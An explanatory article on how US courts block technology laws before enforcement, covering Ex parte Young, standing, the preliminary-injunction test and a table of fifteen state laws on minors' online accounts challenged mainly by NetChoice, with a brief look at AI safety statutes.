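# How technology laws are stopped before they take effect, and what this means for AI safety statutes

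## How can a law be stopped before anyone is punished under it?

In the United States, a state law usually takes effect some months after the governor signs it. Companies that object can use those months to ask a federal court to block it. Lawyers call this a pre-enforcement challenge, because the company sues before the state has enforced the law against it. Technology companies and their trade associations have brought many such suits against state laws on social media, age verification, privacy and artificial intelligence, and judges have often halted the laws while the suits were pending. In other cases the state agreed to hold off, as Colorado did with its AI law.

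AI safety statutes are a newer group of laws that place duties on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent severe harm. They are open to the same kind of suit, and their prospects depend partly on court procedure that began in railroad cases more than a century ago.

### Why the suit names the attorney general

The Eleventh Amendment largely bars private parties from suing a state in federal court, so challengers sue the official who would enforce the law, usually the state attorney general.

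This workaround comes from a dispute over freight prices. In April 1907 Minnesota's legislature capped what railroads could charge to carry certain goods within the state. The cap was to take effect on June 1, and railroad officers and agents who broke it risked up to 90 days in jail. On May 31 railroad shareholders filed nine suits in federal court against the companies, the state's railroad commission and the attorney general, Edward Young. The shareholders said the companies' managers had refused to sue because the penalties for disobeying were too severe to risk.

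The federal court issued a restraining order and, in September, a temporary injunction. The Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Young (1908)* recounts that Young asked a state court the next day to order one railroad to adopt the new rates, and the federal court fined him $100 for contempt. Young argued that the suit against him was really a suit against Minnesota. Eight of the nine justices disagreed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Young* (1908). They reasoned that a state cannot authorize a violation of the federal Constitution, so an official who enforces an unconstitutional law acts without the state's authority, and a court can order that person to stop.

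Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, called the case in effect a suit against the state, since the plaintiffs had sued Young only because he was attorney general. His description of what such suits achieve is hard to dispute. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine, but the basic rule still applies.

The official being sued must have some connection with enforcing the law. If only one official can enforce it, a single order can block its enforcement against the plaintiffs. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit, challenged a Virginia law that limited children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media platform. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted that only the attorney general could enforce the law, so an order against that office would prevent the injury.

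### Showing a threat that has not yet arrived

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so every plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury, a requirement called standing. A company that has not been punished must rely on the threat of enforcement as its injury.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014). In 2010, an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman, Steve Driehaus, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus filed a complaint under a state law that made certain false campaign statements a crime, and a panel of the state elections commission voted 2–1 that there was probable cause. Driehaus then lost the election and withdrew the complaint. Lower courts dismissed the group's suit against the law, and the appeals court thought future enforcement was too speculative.

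The justices unanimously reversed. A plaintiff has to show that it intends to do something arguably protected by the Constitution, that the law arguably forbids it, and that there is a credible threat of prosecution. The threat was credible here because the commission had already acted against the same kind of speech. Any person could file a complaint, the commission handled perhaps 20 to 80 of them a year, and the officials had not disavowed enforcement. The group did not have to admit that it planned to lie, because the Court said nothing in its decisions requires a plaintiff "to confess that he will in fact violate that law."

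A company can usually challenge a new law that directly regulates its business, even if the law has never been enforced. In a 1988 case that the justices cited, booksellers had standing because they could point to 16 books that a new law seemed to cover and to the cost of complying. In the Virginia case, the attorney general disputed whether NetChoice could sue on behalf of its members and their users, but not whether the platforms themselves could sue. The judge held that NetChoice could sue on behalf of both groups, which means one association can bring a case for much of an industry.

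Waiting is also risky, because once a state has opened its own proceedings, a federal court may decline to act until they end. In the Ohio group's case, the trial judge paused the suit while the commission's case ran, and the appeals court refused to block the law in the meantime.

### What a judge weighs

Standing only gets the plaintiff into court. To block the law before trial, it needs a preliminary injunction, a court order barring enforcement until the case is decided. The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). The plaintiff must show that

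- it is likely to win the case in the end (lawyers say "succeed on the merits");
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors it;
- the order would serve the public interest.

*Winter* concerned Navy sonar training off southern California, which environmental groups said was injuring whales and dolphins. Lower courts had restricted the training, and their precedents required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient and required that harm be likely. It then lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged, because the need for a trained fleet plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests. It did not decide whether the plaintiffs were likely to win.

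In free speech cases, the plaintiff's likelihood of success usually comes first. How a judge assesses it depends on the kind of challenge and how strict the legal test is.

In a facial challenge, the plaintiff claims that a law is invalid in all or too many of its applications, while in an as-applied challenge the claim is that it is invalid only for the plaintiff or for particular conduct. As-applied claims need detailed facts about the plaintiff, which are scarce before the law has been in force. Facial claims rest more on the statute's text and suit a trade association better, though *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, made many of them harder to win.

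Strict scrutiny is the hardest test. The law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Courts generally apply it when a law treats speech differently according to its subject or message. Laws that are neutral about content face intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Virginia's time limit exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports, entertainment or online shopping, so the judge treated it as based on content and applied strict scrutiny. She added that it would probably fail intermediate scrutiny too.

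Once a judge finds that a law probably violates free speech, the other three findings tend to follow. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, since damages cannot give back the lost chance to speak. When the government is the defendant, the balance of hardships and the public interest merge into one question, and many courts hold that upholding constitutional rights serves the public interest. The Virginia judge finished discussing likely success on page 24 of her 27-page opinion and covered the other three findings in the remaining pages.

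This shortcut has limits. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) defends a state ban on AI tools that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people. It argues that the regional appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, requires a clear showing of irreparable harm even in speech cases. It also quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's view that a state itself suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks its statutes. The brief presents only one side, but some judges give weight to the second point.

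Challengers who are likely to win may still fail to stop a law from taking effect, as the Supreme Court's handling of a Mississippi social media law shows most clearly. A trial judge had blocked the law, and an appeals court put that order on hold without explanation. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2025) agreed that NetChoice would likely win but voted to leave the law in force because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it. SCOTUSblog reported Mississippi's argument that the law had applied to other sites for more than a year without any identified complaint about access. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Matters On The Shadow Docket?* (2025) pointed out that Kavanaugh had earlier described likely success as the most important factor in emergency requests. Law professor Steve Vladeck's *Justice Kavanaugh and the Equities* found the vote hard to reconcile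 with the justice's earlier positions. The other justices in the majority gave no reasons, so it is unclear how broadly Kavanaugh's reasoning will apply.

### The orders that can halt a law

A preliminary injunction is one of five ways to halt enforcement.

| Measure | Who grants it | How long it lasts | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | The trial judge, sometimes within days | Usually days or weeks, until the judge can hear the request for a preliminary injunction | Only that the emergency justifies a brief hold |
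| Preliminary injunction | The trial judge, after both sides have filed arguments | Until final judgment, unless a higher court lifts it sooner | That the challenger will probably win |
| Injunction pending appeal | The trial judge or a higher court, after a refusal to block the law | Until the appeal ends | That the challenger's case is strong enough to hold the law back during the appeal |
| Final judgment | The trial judge, after full argument and any trial | Permanently, unless a higher court reverses it | Whether the law is valid, as between these parties |
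| Agreed freeze | The state, by a promise to the challenger that a judge often writes into an order | Until the date or event that the two sides choose | Nothing about whether the law is valid |

A restraining order is formally no easier to get than a preliminary injunction, and Minnesota's brief cites the same four factors for both. In practice, the judge has less time and less evidence. Federal rules limit a restraining order issued without notice to the other side to 14 days, though the judge can extend it.

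If the state agrees temporarily not to enforce the law, the challenger doesn't have to prove anything to the court. The state may prefer this to a rushed hearing, and the challenger gets the same relief as from a court order for as long as the state keeps its promise.

### One law, from signature to appeal

Suppose a state passes a law requiring chatbot companies to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and only after giving a company 30 days to fix any violation.

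- May 3, 2027: The governor signs the law, which is to take effect on January 1. Companies can sue from this point if they can show a credible threat.
- June 14: A trade association sues the attorney general and requests a preliminary injunction.
- July 6: The two sides work out a schedule. The attorney general may promise not to enforce the law until the judge rules. *Possible stop: agreed freeze.*
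- December 20: There is no freeze and no ruling, and the effective date is close. The association asks for emergency relief. *Possible stop: temporary restraining order.*
- December 29: The judge rules on the main request. *Possible stop: preliminary injunction.*
- January 1, 2028: The law takes effect, unless one of these steps has already halted enforcement.
- January 5: The loser appeals. If the judge refused to block the law, the association asks for protection during the appeal. *Possible stop: injunction pending appeal.* If the judge blocked it, the attorney general asks the appeals court for a stay of the injunction, which would let enforcement begin. Either side can take its emergency request on to the Supreme Court.
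- January 31: This is the first day on which the attorney general could take a company to court.
- November 2028: The appeals court decides whether the December ruling was right. *Possible stop: an order reversing the judge's refusal.*
- March 2030: After gathering evidence, the trial judge decides the case itself. *Possible stop: final judgment with a permanent injunction.* The loser can appeal again.

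A law can take effect before a court blocks it. Virginia's governor signed the one-hour limit on May 2, 2025, and NetChoice did not sue until November 17. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The judge heard argument on January 16 and issued the injunction on February 27, after the law had been in force for eight weeks. The attorney general argued that a challenger who waits six months cannot be facing an emergency. The judge rejected this argument because NetChoice had sued before the law took effect and 75 days before any enforcement action was possible.

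Minnesota made the same argument about a much tighter schedule. The AI company xAI sued on July 27, 2026, over a ban signed on May 7 and due to take effect on August 1. The state's lawyers pointed out that the challengers to a ban on prediction markets, which had the same effective date, had all sued by early June and left the court time to rule.

### A forecast that can be wrong

To decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a judge estimates who will win, often with little evidence. The Minnesota railroad suits show how wrong that estimate can be. After *Ex parte Young*, the trial court took extensive evidence and permanently blocked the state's rates. But in the *Minnesota Rate Cases* (1913), six years after the shareholders sued, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rates for two of the three railroads before it because there was too little proof that the rates were ruinously low.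 The rates stayed blocked only for the third railroad.

Some cases end before a court makes a final ruling. Virginia once suspended the licenses of drivers who had not paid court fines. Howe's *Court limits right to attorney's fees for some civil rights suits* reports that a judge blocked the law with a preliminary injunction and the legislature then repealed it. The drivers asked the state to pay their lawyers, as federal law allows for the "prevailing party" in a civil rights case. Most lower courts would have been receptive to that request, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). In *Lackey v. Stinnie*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) refused it by seven votes to two, because the drivers had won only a "transient victory" and no court had conclusively resolved their claims.

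## Which social media, age verification and privacy laws were halted, and where do they stand now?

In October 1998 President Bill Clinton signed the Child Online Protection Act, which required commercial websites to keep minors away from sexual material judged harmful to them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued immediately. A federal judge in Philadelphia halted the law within weeks and issued a preliminary injunction in early 1999.

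The case then stayed in the federal courts for a decade. An appeals court upheld the injunction, the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2002, and the appeals court ruled against the law again. In 2004 the Supreme Court left the injunction in place but called for a trial, which began in 2006. The trial judge blocked the law permanently in 2007, the appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the final appeal in January 2009. The government never enforced the law, although for eight of those years only a preliminary order blocked it.

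Since 2022, the contested laws have mostly been state laws, and they cover much more than pornography. Many require social media companies to check users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account. Others regulate privacy settings, personalized feeds, warning labels or app stores. Trial judges have blocked most of the prominent laws at least in part, but appeals courts have since lifted or narrowed several of those blocks.

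### Fifteen state measures

The table lists 15 state measures in the order governors signed them. All of them regulate how minors use online services, and courts have ruled on whether to block each one. "First ruling" means the first decision on any request to halt the law, including an emergency request. Arkansas's two acts of 2025 count as one measure because a single suit challenged both.

| Measure | Signed | Effective date | Suit | First ruling | Blocked before taking effect? | Latest confirmed position |
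|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Age-Appropriate Design Code (privacy and design duties) | Sept. 2022 | July 1, 2024 | Dec. 14, 2022 | Sept. 18, 2023: blocked | Yes | Block narrowed March 12, 2026; many provisions now enforceable |
| Arkansas Act 689 (age checks, parental consent) | April 2023 | Sept. 1, 2023 | June 29, 2023 | Aug. 31, 2023: blocked | Yes | Permanently blocked March 31, 2025 |
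| Texas HB 18 (age registration, limits on ads and content) | June 2023 | Sept. 1, 2024 | July 30, 2024 | Aug. 30, 2024: partly blocked | In part | Appeals ruling July 24, 2026; result unconfirmed |
| Louisiana SB 162 (age checks, parental consent, ad limits) | June 2023 | July 1, 2025, after a delay | March 18, 2025 | Dec. 15, 2025: permanently blocked | No | Blocked as of Jan. 2026 |
| Ohio parental notification act | July 2023 | Jan. 15, 2024 | Jan. 5, 2024 | Jan. 8, 2024: emergency order | Yes | Block reversed June 18, 2026; reversal put on hold Aug. 17 |
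| Utah social media law (second version) | March 2024 | Oct. 1, 2024 | Dec. 18, 2023 | Sept. 10, 2024: blocked | Yes | Blocked as of Jan. 2026 |
| Florida HB 3 (no accounts under 14) | March 2024 | Jan. 1, 2025 | Oct. 2024 | March 2025: refused | No | Enforceable; later block lifted Nov. 25, 2025 and canceled Oct. 14, 2026 |
| Georgia SB 351 (age checks, parental consent) | April 2024 | July 1, 2025 | May 1, 2025 | June 26, 2025: blocked | Yes | Block struck down Oct. 15, 2026 |
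| Mississippi HB 1126 (age checks, parental consent) | April 2024 | July 1, 2024 | June 3, 2024 | July 1, 2024: blocked | Same day | Enforceable since summer 2025 |
| Tennessee HB 1891 (age checks, parental consent) | May 2024 | Jan. 1, 2025 | Oct. 3, 2024 | Feb. 14, 2025: emergency order refused | Never blocked | Back before the trial judge since late Aug. 2026 |
| Colorado HB 24-1136 (health warnings for minors) | June 2024 | Jan. 1, 2026 | Aug. 2025 | Nov. 6, 2025: blocked | Yes | Blocked as of Nov. 2025 |
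| California SB 976 (personalized feeds, notifications) | Sept. 2024 | Jan. 1, 2025; age checks Jan. 1, 2027 | Nov. 12, 2024 | Dec. 31, 2024: partly blocked | In part | Challenge mostly failed on appeal Sept. 9, 2025 |
| Arkansas Acts 900 and 901 | Spring 2025 | Unconfirmed | June 27, 2025 | Dec. 15, 2025: Act 901 blocked | Unconfirmed | Act 900 also blocked April 20, 2026 |
| Virginia SB 854 (one-hour daily limit) | May 2025 | Jan. 1, 2026 | Nov. 17, 2025 | Feb. 27, 2026: blocked | No | Blocked Feb. 2026; appeal filed |
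| Texas app store law (age checks, parental consent) | May 2025 | Jan. 1, 2026 | Oct. 16, 2025 | Dec. 23, 2025: blocked | Yes | Blocked as of Dec. 2025 |

Later rulings may have changed the entries whose latest date is in 2025 or early 2026.

The list omits other laws that have been in court, including Nebraska's limits on minors' accounts and laws in Maryland and Minnesota. Laws requiring age checks on pornography sites are a separate group, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025.

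Counting only challenged laws makes blocking look more common than it is. A law that nobody sues over takes effect, as most of the general consumer privacy laws in about 20 states did. Challengers also choose their targets, so a law on this list is probably legally weaker than average, or at least more costly to the industry. Reversals, by contrast, are probably undercounted, because several of the blocks are recent and appeals courts may not have reviewed them yet.

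### Most early blocks came at the last minute

Judges blocked seven of the 15 measures, and parts of two more, before their effective dates. They blocked Mississippi's law on its effective date and the Florida, Louisiana and Virginia laws only afterward. No court has blocked Tennessee's law. The remaining measure is a pair of Arkansas laws, counted as one, whose effective dates are unconfirmed.

Six of the nine early blocks came within ten days of the date the law was due to take effect. The blocks on Arkansas's first law and California's SB 976 each came one day before, and Judge Amy Totenberg blocked Georgia's law five days before (Fortune, 2025). A company preparing for such a law may therefore have to build its age checks without knowing whether it will need them.

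The median time from lawsuit to first ruling was between two and three months. The shortest was three days, in Ohio, where NetChoice dates its complaint to January 5, 2024, and the emergency order to January 8, a week before the law was to take effect. The longest were about nine months, in California (for the Design Code), Louisiana and Utah.

Those three cases were slow for different reasons. NetChoice challenged the Design Code 18 months before it was to take effect, so the judge had little reason to hurry. Louisiana's first ruling was also the trial court's final judgment. In Utah, NetChoice sued over an act that the governor signed in March 2023, but while the case was pending the state postponed that act and then replaced it in March 2024. The judge blocked the replacement three weeks before its start date.

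A law can take effect before a court rules on a request to block it, even when the challenger sues months ahead. NetChoice sued Tennessee on October 3, 2024, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day, but the state's law took effect on January 1, 2025, with that request undecided. NetChoice then asked for an emergency order. The judge refused the emergency order in February and the preliminary injunction in June.

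### Many of the blocks did not last

Judges eventually blocked 14 of the 15 measures at least in part. Appeals courts have since narrowed, suspended or reversed at least five of those blocks, in California (the Design Code), Florida, Georgia, Mississippi and Ohio. A broader count would add a sixth, for California's SB 976. The Ninth Circuit appeals court halted that entire law in January 2025 while it considered NetChoice's appeal, then allowed most of it to proceed that September.

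The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, canceled the injunction against Florida's HB 3 on October 14, 2026. The law bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The next day, the court rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law. Judge Kevin Newsom wrote both opinions for unanimous panels, according to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) and Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

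NetChoice and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, sued to block Florida's law in October 2024. The trial judge first refused, then blocked the law after the groups amended their complaint, when it was already in force. NetChoice dates this preliminary injunction to June 3, 2025. On November 25, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the injunction while the appeal continued, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). Two of the three judges supported that order, Orlando Weekly reported.

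Florida also tried to enforce HB 3 while its validity was in dispute. In April 2025, before any court had blocked the law, the state's attorney general sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, for allegedly opening accounts for children aged 13 and younger. That August, a judge refused to order Snap to comply. The Straits Times reported that the Eleventh Circuit set aside that ruling on October 14, 2026, and sent the case back to state court. So a company can face an enforcement suit in one court while its trade group challenges the same law in another.

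The trial judge first blocked Ohio's social media law with an emergency order, then issued a preliminary injunction in February 2024 and a permanent one in April 2025. A divided Sixth Circuit panel reversed him on June 18, 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reported.

That did not put the law into force immediately, because an appeals ruling normally takes effect only once the court issues a formal order called a mandate. On August 17, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit agreed to withhold the mandate while NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to take the case. NetChoice had 90 days from the appeals court's final judgment to file its petition. It was still preparing the petition in late October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

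California's Design Code is harder to classify. The first injunction, in September 2023, blocked the whole law. The Ninth Circuit upheld only part of that order in August 2024, and the trial judge blocked the law again in March 2025. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit narrowed the second injunction too. NetChoice called this a major victory and said five of the six substantive provisions it had challenged remained blocked. Kilpatrick's *Ninth Circuit Allows Key Provisions of the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* instead emphasized that the court had found the complete block too broad.

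NetChoice's tally covers only the provisions it challenged individually, but businesses also have to follow the rest of the law. The law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026) listed the duties that could now take effect, including estimating minors' ages, setting high privacy by default and giving notices that children can understand. Rules on certain uses of minors' data and a ban on "dark patterns" (designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make) stayed blocked. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) counted these among the law's most consequential provisions. Both sides won something substantial, and the law is best described as partly in force.

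The Design Code could be halted again, because NetChoice can return to the trial judge with more evidence. When NetChoice renewed its challenge once before, the state agreed to pause enforcement (Holland & Knight, 2026).

Even a block that is later reversed can delay a law by more than a year. Georgia's law was due to take effect on July 1, 2025, and the injunction delayed it for more than 15 months. The parts of California's Design Code that survived became enforceable about 21 months late. Ohio's law was 31 months past its effective date when the Sixth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, and the state had still not been able to enforce the law against NetChoice's members.

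Mississippi's law went through a similar but longer series of court rulings. The state has been able to enforce it since the summer of 2025, when the Supreme Court declined to restore the block.

### Blocks that were still standing

Arkansas has repeatedly lost in court. A federal judge permanently blocked its first age-check law, Act 689, on March 31, 2025. The state then adopted Acts 900 and 901, and NetChoice sued again on June 27. The court blocked Act 901 that December. NetChoice asked for an order against Act 900 in January 2026 and got it on April 20.

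Louisiana's SB 162 has been under a permanent injunction since December 2025. In January 2026 AEI, a Washington think tank, listed Louisiana, Utah and Georgia among the states whose laws NetChoice had blocked. The block on Georgia's law ended nine months later.

Colorado's law, unlike most of the others, requires platforms to give minors information about health effects and does not restrict their accounts. The legislature passed it in 2024, to take effect on January 1, 2026. Judge William Martínez blocked it in early November 2025. The Center Square's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) reported that the order would last until the case was fully resolved. Virginia has appealed the order blocking its one-hour limit.

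Two of the listed laws are from Texas. HB 18 imposes several duties on digital services, and judges have treated those duties separately. In its July 24 opinion, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) described challenges to rules on registering users' ages, showing targeted ads to minors and verifying age on sites where more than a third of the content is obscene. The other law requires app stores to check ages and obtain parental consent, but a judge blocked it nine days before it was to take effect.

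### One trade group brings most of the cases

NetChoice was a plaintiff in 14 of the 15 challenges. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and a group of students challenged the remaining law, the Texas app store law. The association also joined NetChoice in challenging Florida's HB 3 and Texas's HB 18.

NetChoice was founded in 2001, is based in Washington and had revenue of about $22.6 million in 2024. It opened a litigation center in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Online Age-Check State Laws Run Into Constitutional Headwinds*, while its case against Arkansas's first law was under way. NetChoice (2025) reported filing ten new cases in 2025 against targets in nine states. Because it sues so often, it can reuse arguments from one state in the next and cite its earlier wins as precedent.

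It got at least part of the law blocked in the first ruling in 12 of its 14 cases here. The exceptions were Tennessee and Florida, and in Florida it won an injunction on its second attempt. The 12 include the SB 976 case, in which the first ruling left most of the law in place.

Its record on appeal is much weaker. In all five cases where a state appealed a block and the result is confirmed, the appeals court removed or narrowed the block. Texas's HB 18 is not one of the five. Five cases are too few to predict how the pending appeals will end, but they show that a first-round win rate overstates how many laws will stay blocked.

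NetChoice's own summaries need similarly careful reading. It counted four permanent injunctions in 2025, against Arkansas's Act 689, the Ohio and Louisiana laws, and a Maryland rule that barred companies from telling customers that a tax on digital advertising had raised prices. But the Sixth Circuit reversed the Ohio injunction the following June.

In Tennessee, too, the headline differed from the practical result. In late August 2026, NetChoice announced that it had won its appeal, but the Sixth Circuit did not block the state's social media law, which had then been in effect for almost 20 months. The court set aside the trial judge's refusal to block the law and told the judge to reconsider NetChoice's request. MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) described the result more exactly in its title.

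## Why do courts find that age checks and limits on minors' accounts probably violate free speech?

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. The Court held that minors have free speech rights, and that a state cannot keep protected speech from them just because lawmakers think it unsuitable. States may restrict material that is obscene for minors, but the Court refused to treat violence the same way.

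Trial judges have relied heavily on *Brown* when blocking social media laws. They generally reason that the law singles out certain sites because of their content, keeps minors from lawful speech, makes adults prove their age and goes further than the state needs to. States dispute every part of this reasoning, and some appeals judges now agree with them.

### When exemptions depend on subject matter

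Virginia's legislature unanimously passed SB 854, the one-hour daily limit for under-16s. Judge Patricia Giles of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting children. She relied on a pediatrician's evidence, which NetChoice did not dispute, that social media can be addictive and that excessive use contributes to anxiety, depression and self-harm. She still blocked the law, largely because of how the legislature had written it.

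The problem began with the definition of a social media platform, which exempted news, sports and certain other topics, along with interactive games and services made up mainly of material the provider selects. Officials therefore have to look at what a service carries to know whether the limit applies. Giles relied on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that a town's rules on outdoor signs were based on content because they treated political signs, among others, as a separate category. It did not matter that the town favored no political view.

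Virginia argued that children could spend their hour on whatever they liked, but Giles answered that this did not cure the law's distinction between topics. The state also argued that the law distinguished between forms of media, since it covered users' posts and not programs a provider had chosen. Its lawyers wrote that "binge watching *Bluey*" did not raise the same mental health concerns as "doomscrolling on Instagram." Giles took this comparison as confirmation that the state favored some speakers because it preferred their content.

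That last step is debatable. A legislature that worries more about endless feeds than about cartoons may be reacting to a product's design rather than its message, although SB 854's definition never mentioned endless feeds.

Florida's HB 3 does use design as its test. The law covers a platform with features such as autoplay only if at least 10% of the platform's users under 16 average two or more hours a day there, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. In November 2025, when the Eleventh Circuit first let Florida enforce the law, the majority found it probably content neutral and likely to survive intermediate scrutiny, the business news site PYMNTS reported.

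A law that avoids strict scrutiny may still fail intermediate scrutiny. Giles thought SB 854 would fail that test too, because it covered so much harmless speech and burdened adults. She also found it inconsistent that a law against addictive products exempted video games, even though the World Health Organization recognizes a gaming disorder.

### A limit that parents can lift

Virginia's best defense was that SB 854 did not ban anything, since parents could raise or lower its default limit. The state compared this default to a hypothetical law that the justices discussed in *Brown*, which would require concert promoters to turn away minors whose parents had told the promoters not to admit them.

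Giles distinguished SB 854 from the concert example, in which the state enforces a rule that parents made. Under SB 854, the state makes the rule and parents have to undo it. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court had rejected government authority of that kind, "subject only to a parental veto."

The state has kept to its argument on appeal. The Virginia Attorney General's *Virginia Opening Brief* (2026) calls the limit a "Parental Control Provision" and objects that NetChoice challenged the whole law without building a factual record. In August 2026, a divided Fourth Circuit refused to let the state enforce SB 854, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* (2026). Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reported that at a hearing in late October, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and seemed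 to support the injunction.

Ohio had more success with a different answer to *Brown*. Judge Eric Clay wrote the lead opinion when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit revived the state's parental-consent law in June 2026. He agreed that the law was based on content, because it exempted comments on established news sites and required officials to consider factors such as subject matter and the presence of child celebrities when deciding which sites it covered. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, but found that the law passed.

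Clay reasoned that California had wanted to keep particular content from children, while Ohio did not regulate what they could see. Ohio wanted parents involved because it saw unsupervised use itself as the danger. On this view, even a parent who allows the account reduces the harm, because the parent knows the child has it.

Clay also thought Ohio had better evidence than California, which had admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Ohio relied on a Surgeon General's advisory and on research connecting social media with depression and distorted body image. Clay acknowledged that much of this evidence showed only correlation, but he said some experiments suggested causation.

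No other judge on the panel joined that conclusion. Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not met the requirements for a facial challenge, and she doubted that strict scrutiny should apply. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented because he thought the law failed strict scrutiny. No majority therefore held that a parental-consent law can survive strict scrutiny. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, argued that even the result was wrong.

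Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not assert the rights of its members' young users. Clay reasoned that the platforms profit from holding children's attention, so their interests may conflict with the children's. Giles had let NetChoice assert minors' rights, partly because a trade association had done the same in *Brown*. If other courts follow the Sixth Circuit, trade groups will have to rely more on the platforms' own right to select and present speech.

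### The burden on adults, and what else the state could do

A platform has to check every user's age to find out who is under 16. Giles weighed this against SB 854 because adults would have to show their age before reaching speech that is lawful for everyone. When Judge Amy Totenberg blocked Georgia's law in June 2025, she also said the law would chill anonymous speech, according to Fortune.

The burden depends on the type of age check. SB 854 required "commercially reasonable" methods and gave the example of a neutral age screen, which usually just asks for a date of birth. That is much less intrusive than uploading an ID, and Giles did not explore the difference in the opinion.

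Under strict scrutiny, a state also has to show that no less restrictive measure would achieve its goal. Giles pointed out that parents can restrict their children's phones and that many platforms and devices have parental controls. Virginia argued that these tools were not working because parents did not use them. She responded that the question was whether less restrictive alternatives existed, not whether SB 854 would be effective.

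That answer was too quick, because *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court case she cited, concerns alternatives that would actually serve the government's purpose, so it matters whether parents use the tools. She then made a stronger point, that before restricting speech Virginia could work with companies on advertising campaigns to teach parents how the controls work.

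She also found that the law was too broad. A child would need a parent's permission to watch an online church service on YouTube for more than an hour, but not to watch religious programs of the same length on a streaming service that chose its own shows.

### Why part of Nebraska's law survived

Nebraska passed LB 383, which places several duties on social media companies, in May 2025, and it was to take effect on July 1, 2026. Four days before that date, the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska blocked two of the duties in *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026) and let the state enforce the others.

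| What a platform must do | Did NetChoice challenge it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check the age of anyone opening an account | Yes | Blocked |
| Get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account | Yes | Blocked |
| Let parents see a minor's posts and messages | Yes | Enforceable |
| Let parents control privacy and account settings | No | Enforceable |
| Let parents monitor and limit time on the platform | No | Enforceable |

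The state first argued that the law regulated contracts, not speech. The Georgia Attorney General made the same argument, describing Georgia's law as a rule on "minors contracting with corporations to access locations." If courts accepted this argument, they would ask only whether the law was rational, and almost any law would pass that test.

Judge John Gerrard compared LB 383 with the laws in two Supreme Court cases. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the law pressed TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and the justices treated it as a regulation of corporate control. The law in *Brown* also regulated a business transaction, the sale of a game, but it directly limited what minors could see. Gerrard thought LB 383 was closer to the law in *Brown*, because users need an account to participate fully in a platform, and the age check applies only where account holders can communicate through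 posts. He noted that most courts had applied some free speech scrutiny to such laws, but listed 2026 decisions from the Fifth and Ninth Circuits that went the other way.

He then found that LB 383 was based on content because it exempted sites that mainly offer career development opportunities. He considered that exemption alone enough to trigger strict scrutiny. A platform could escape the law by switching its subject to careers while keeping every addictive feature. Nebraska said the regulated platforms were special because they had addictive designs and weak parental controls, but the law did not use those traits to decide which sites it covered.

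LB 383 failed strict scrutiny because of the same mismatch. The state's expert tied worsening mental health to personalized feeds and to content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, but the law applied to almost any site where account holders share posts with one another. That included Dreamwidth, which has no personalized feed, and Nextdoor, a neighborhood network that few minors use.

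Nebraska had a stronger case than California had in *Brown* that existing controls were not enough. The video game industry already ran a system that did much to keep adult games from children, while Gerrard recognized evidence that controls on social media work poorly, since minors can lie about their age or log in away from home. But that evidence did not justify a law so much broader than the problem.

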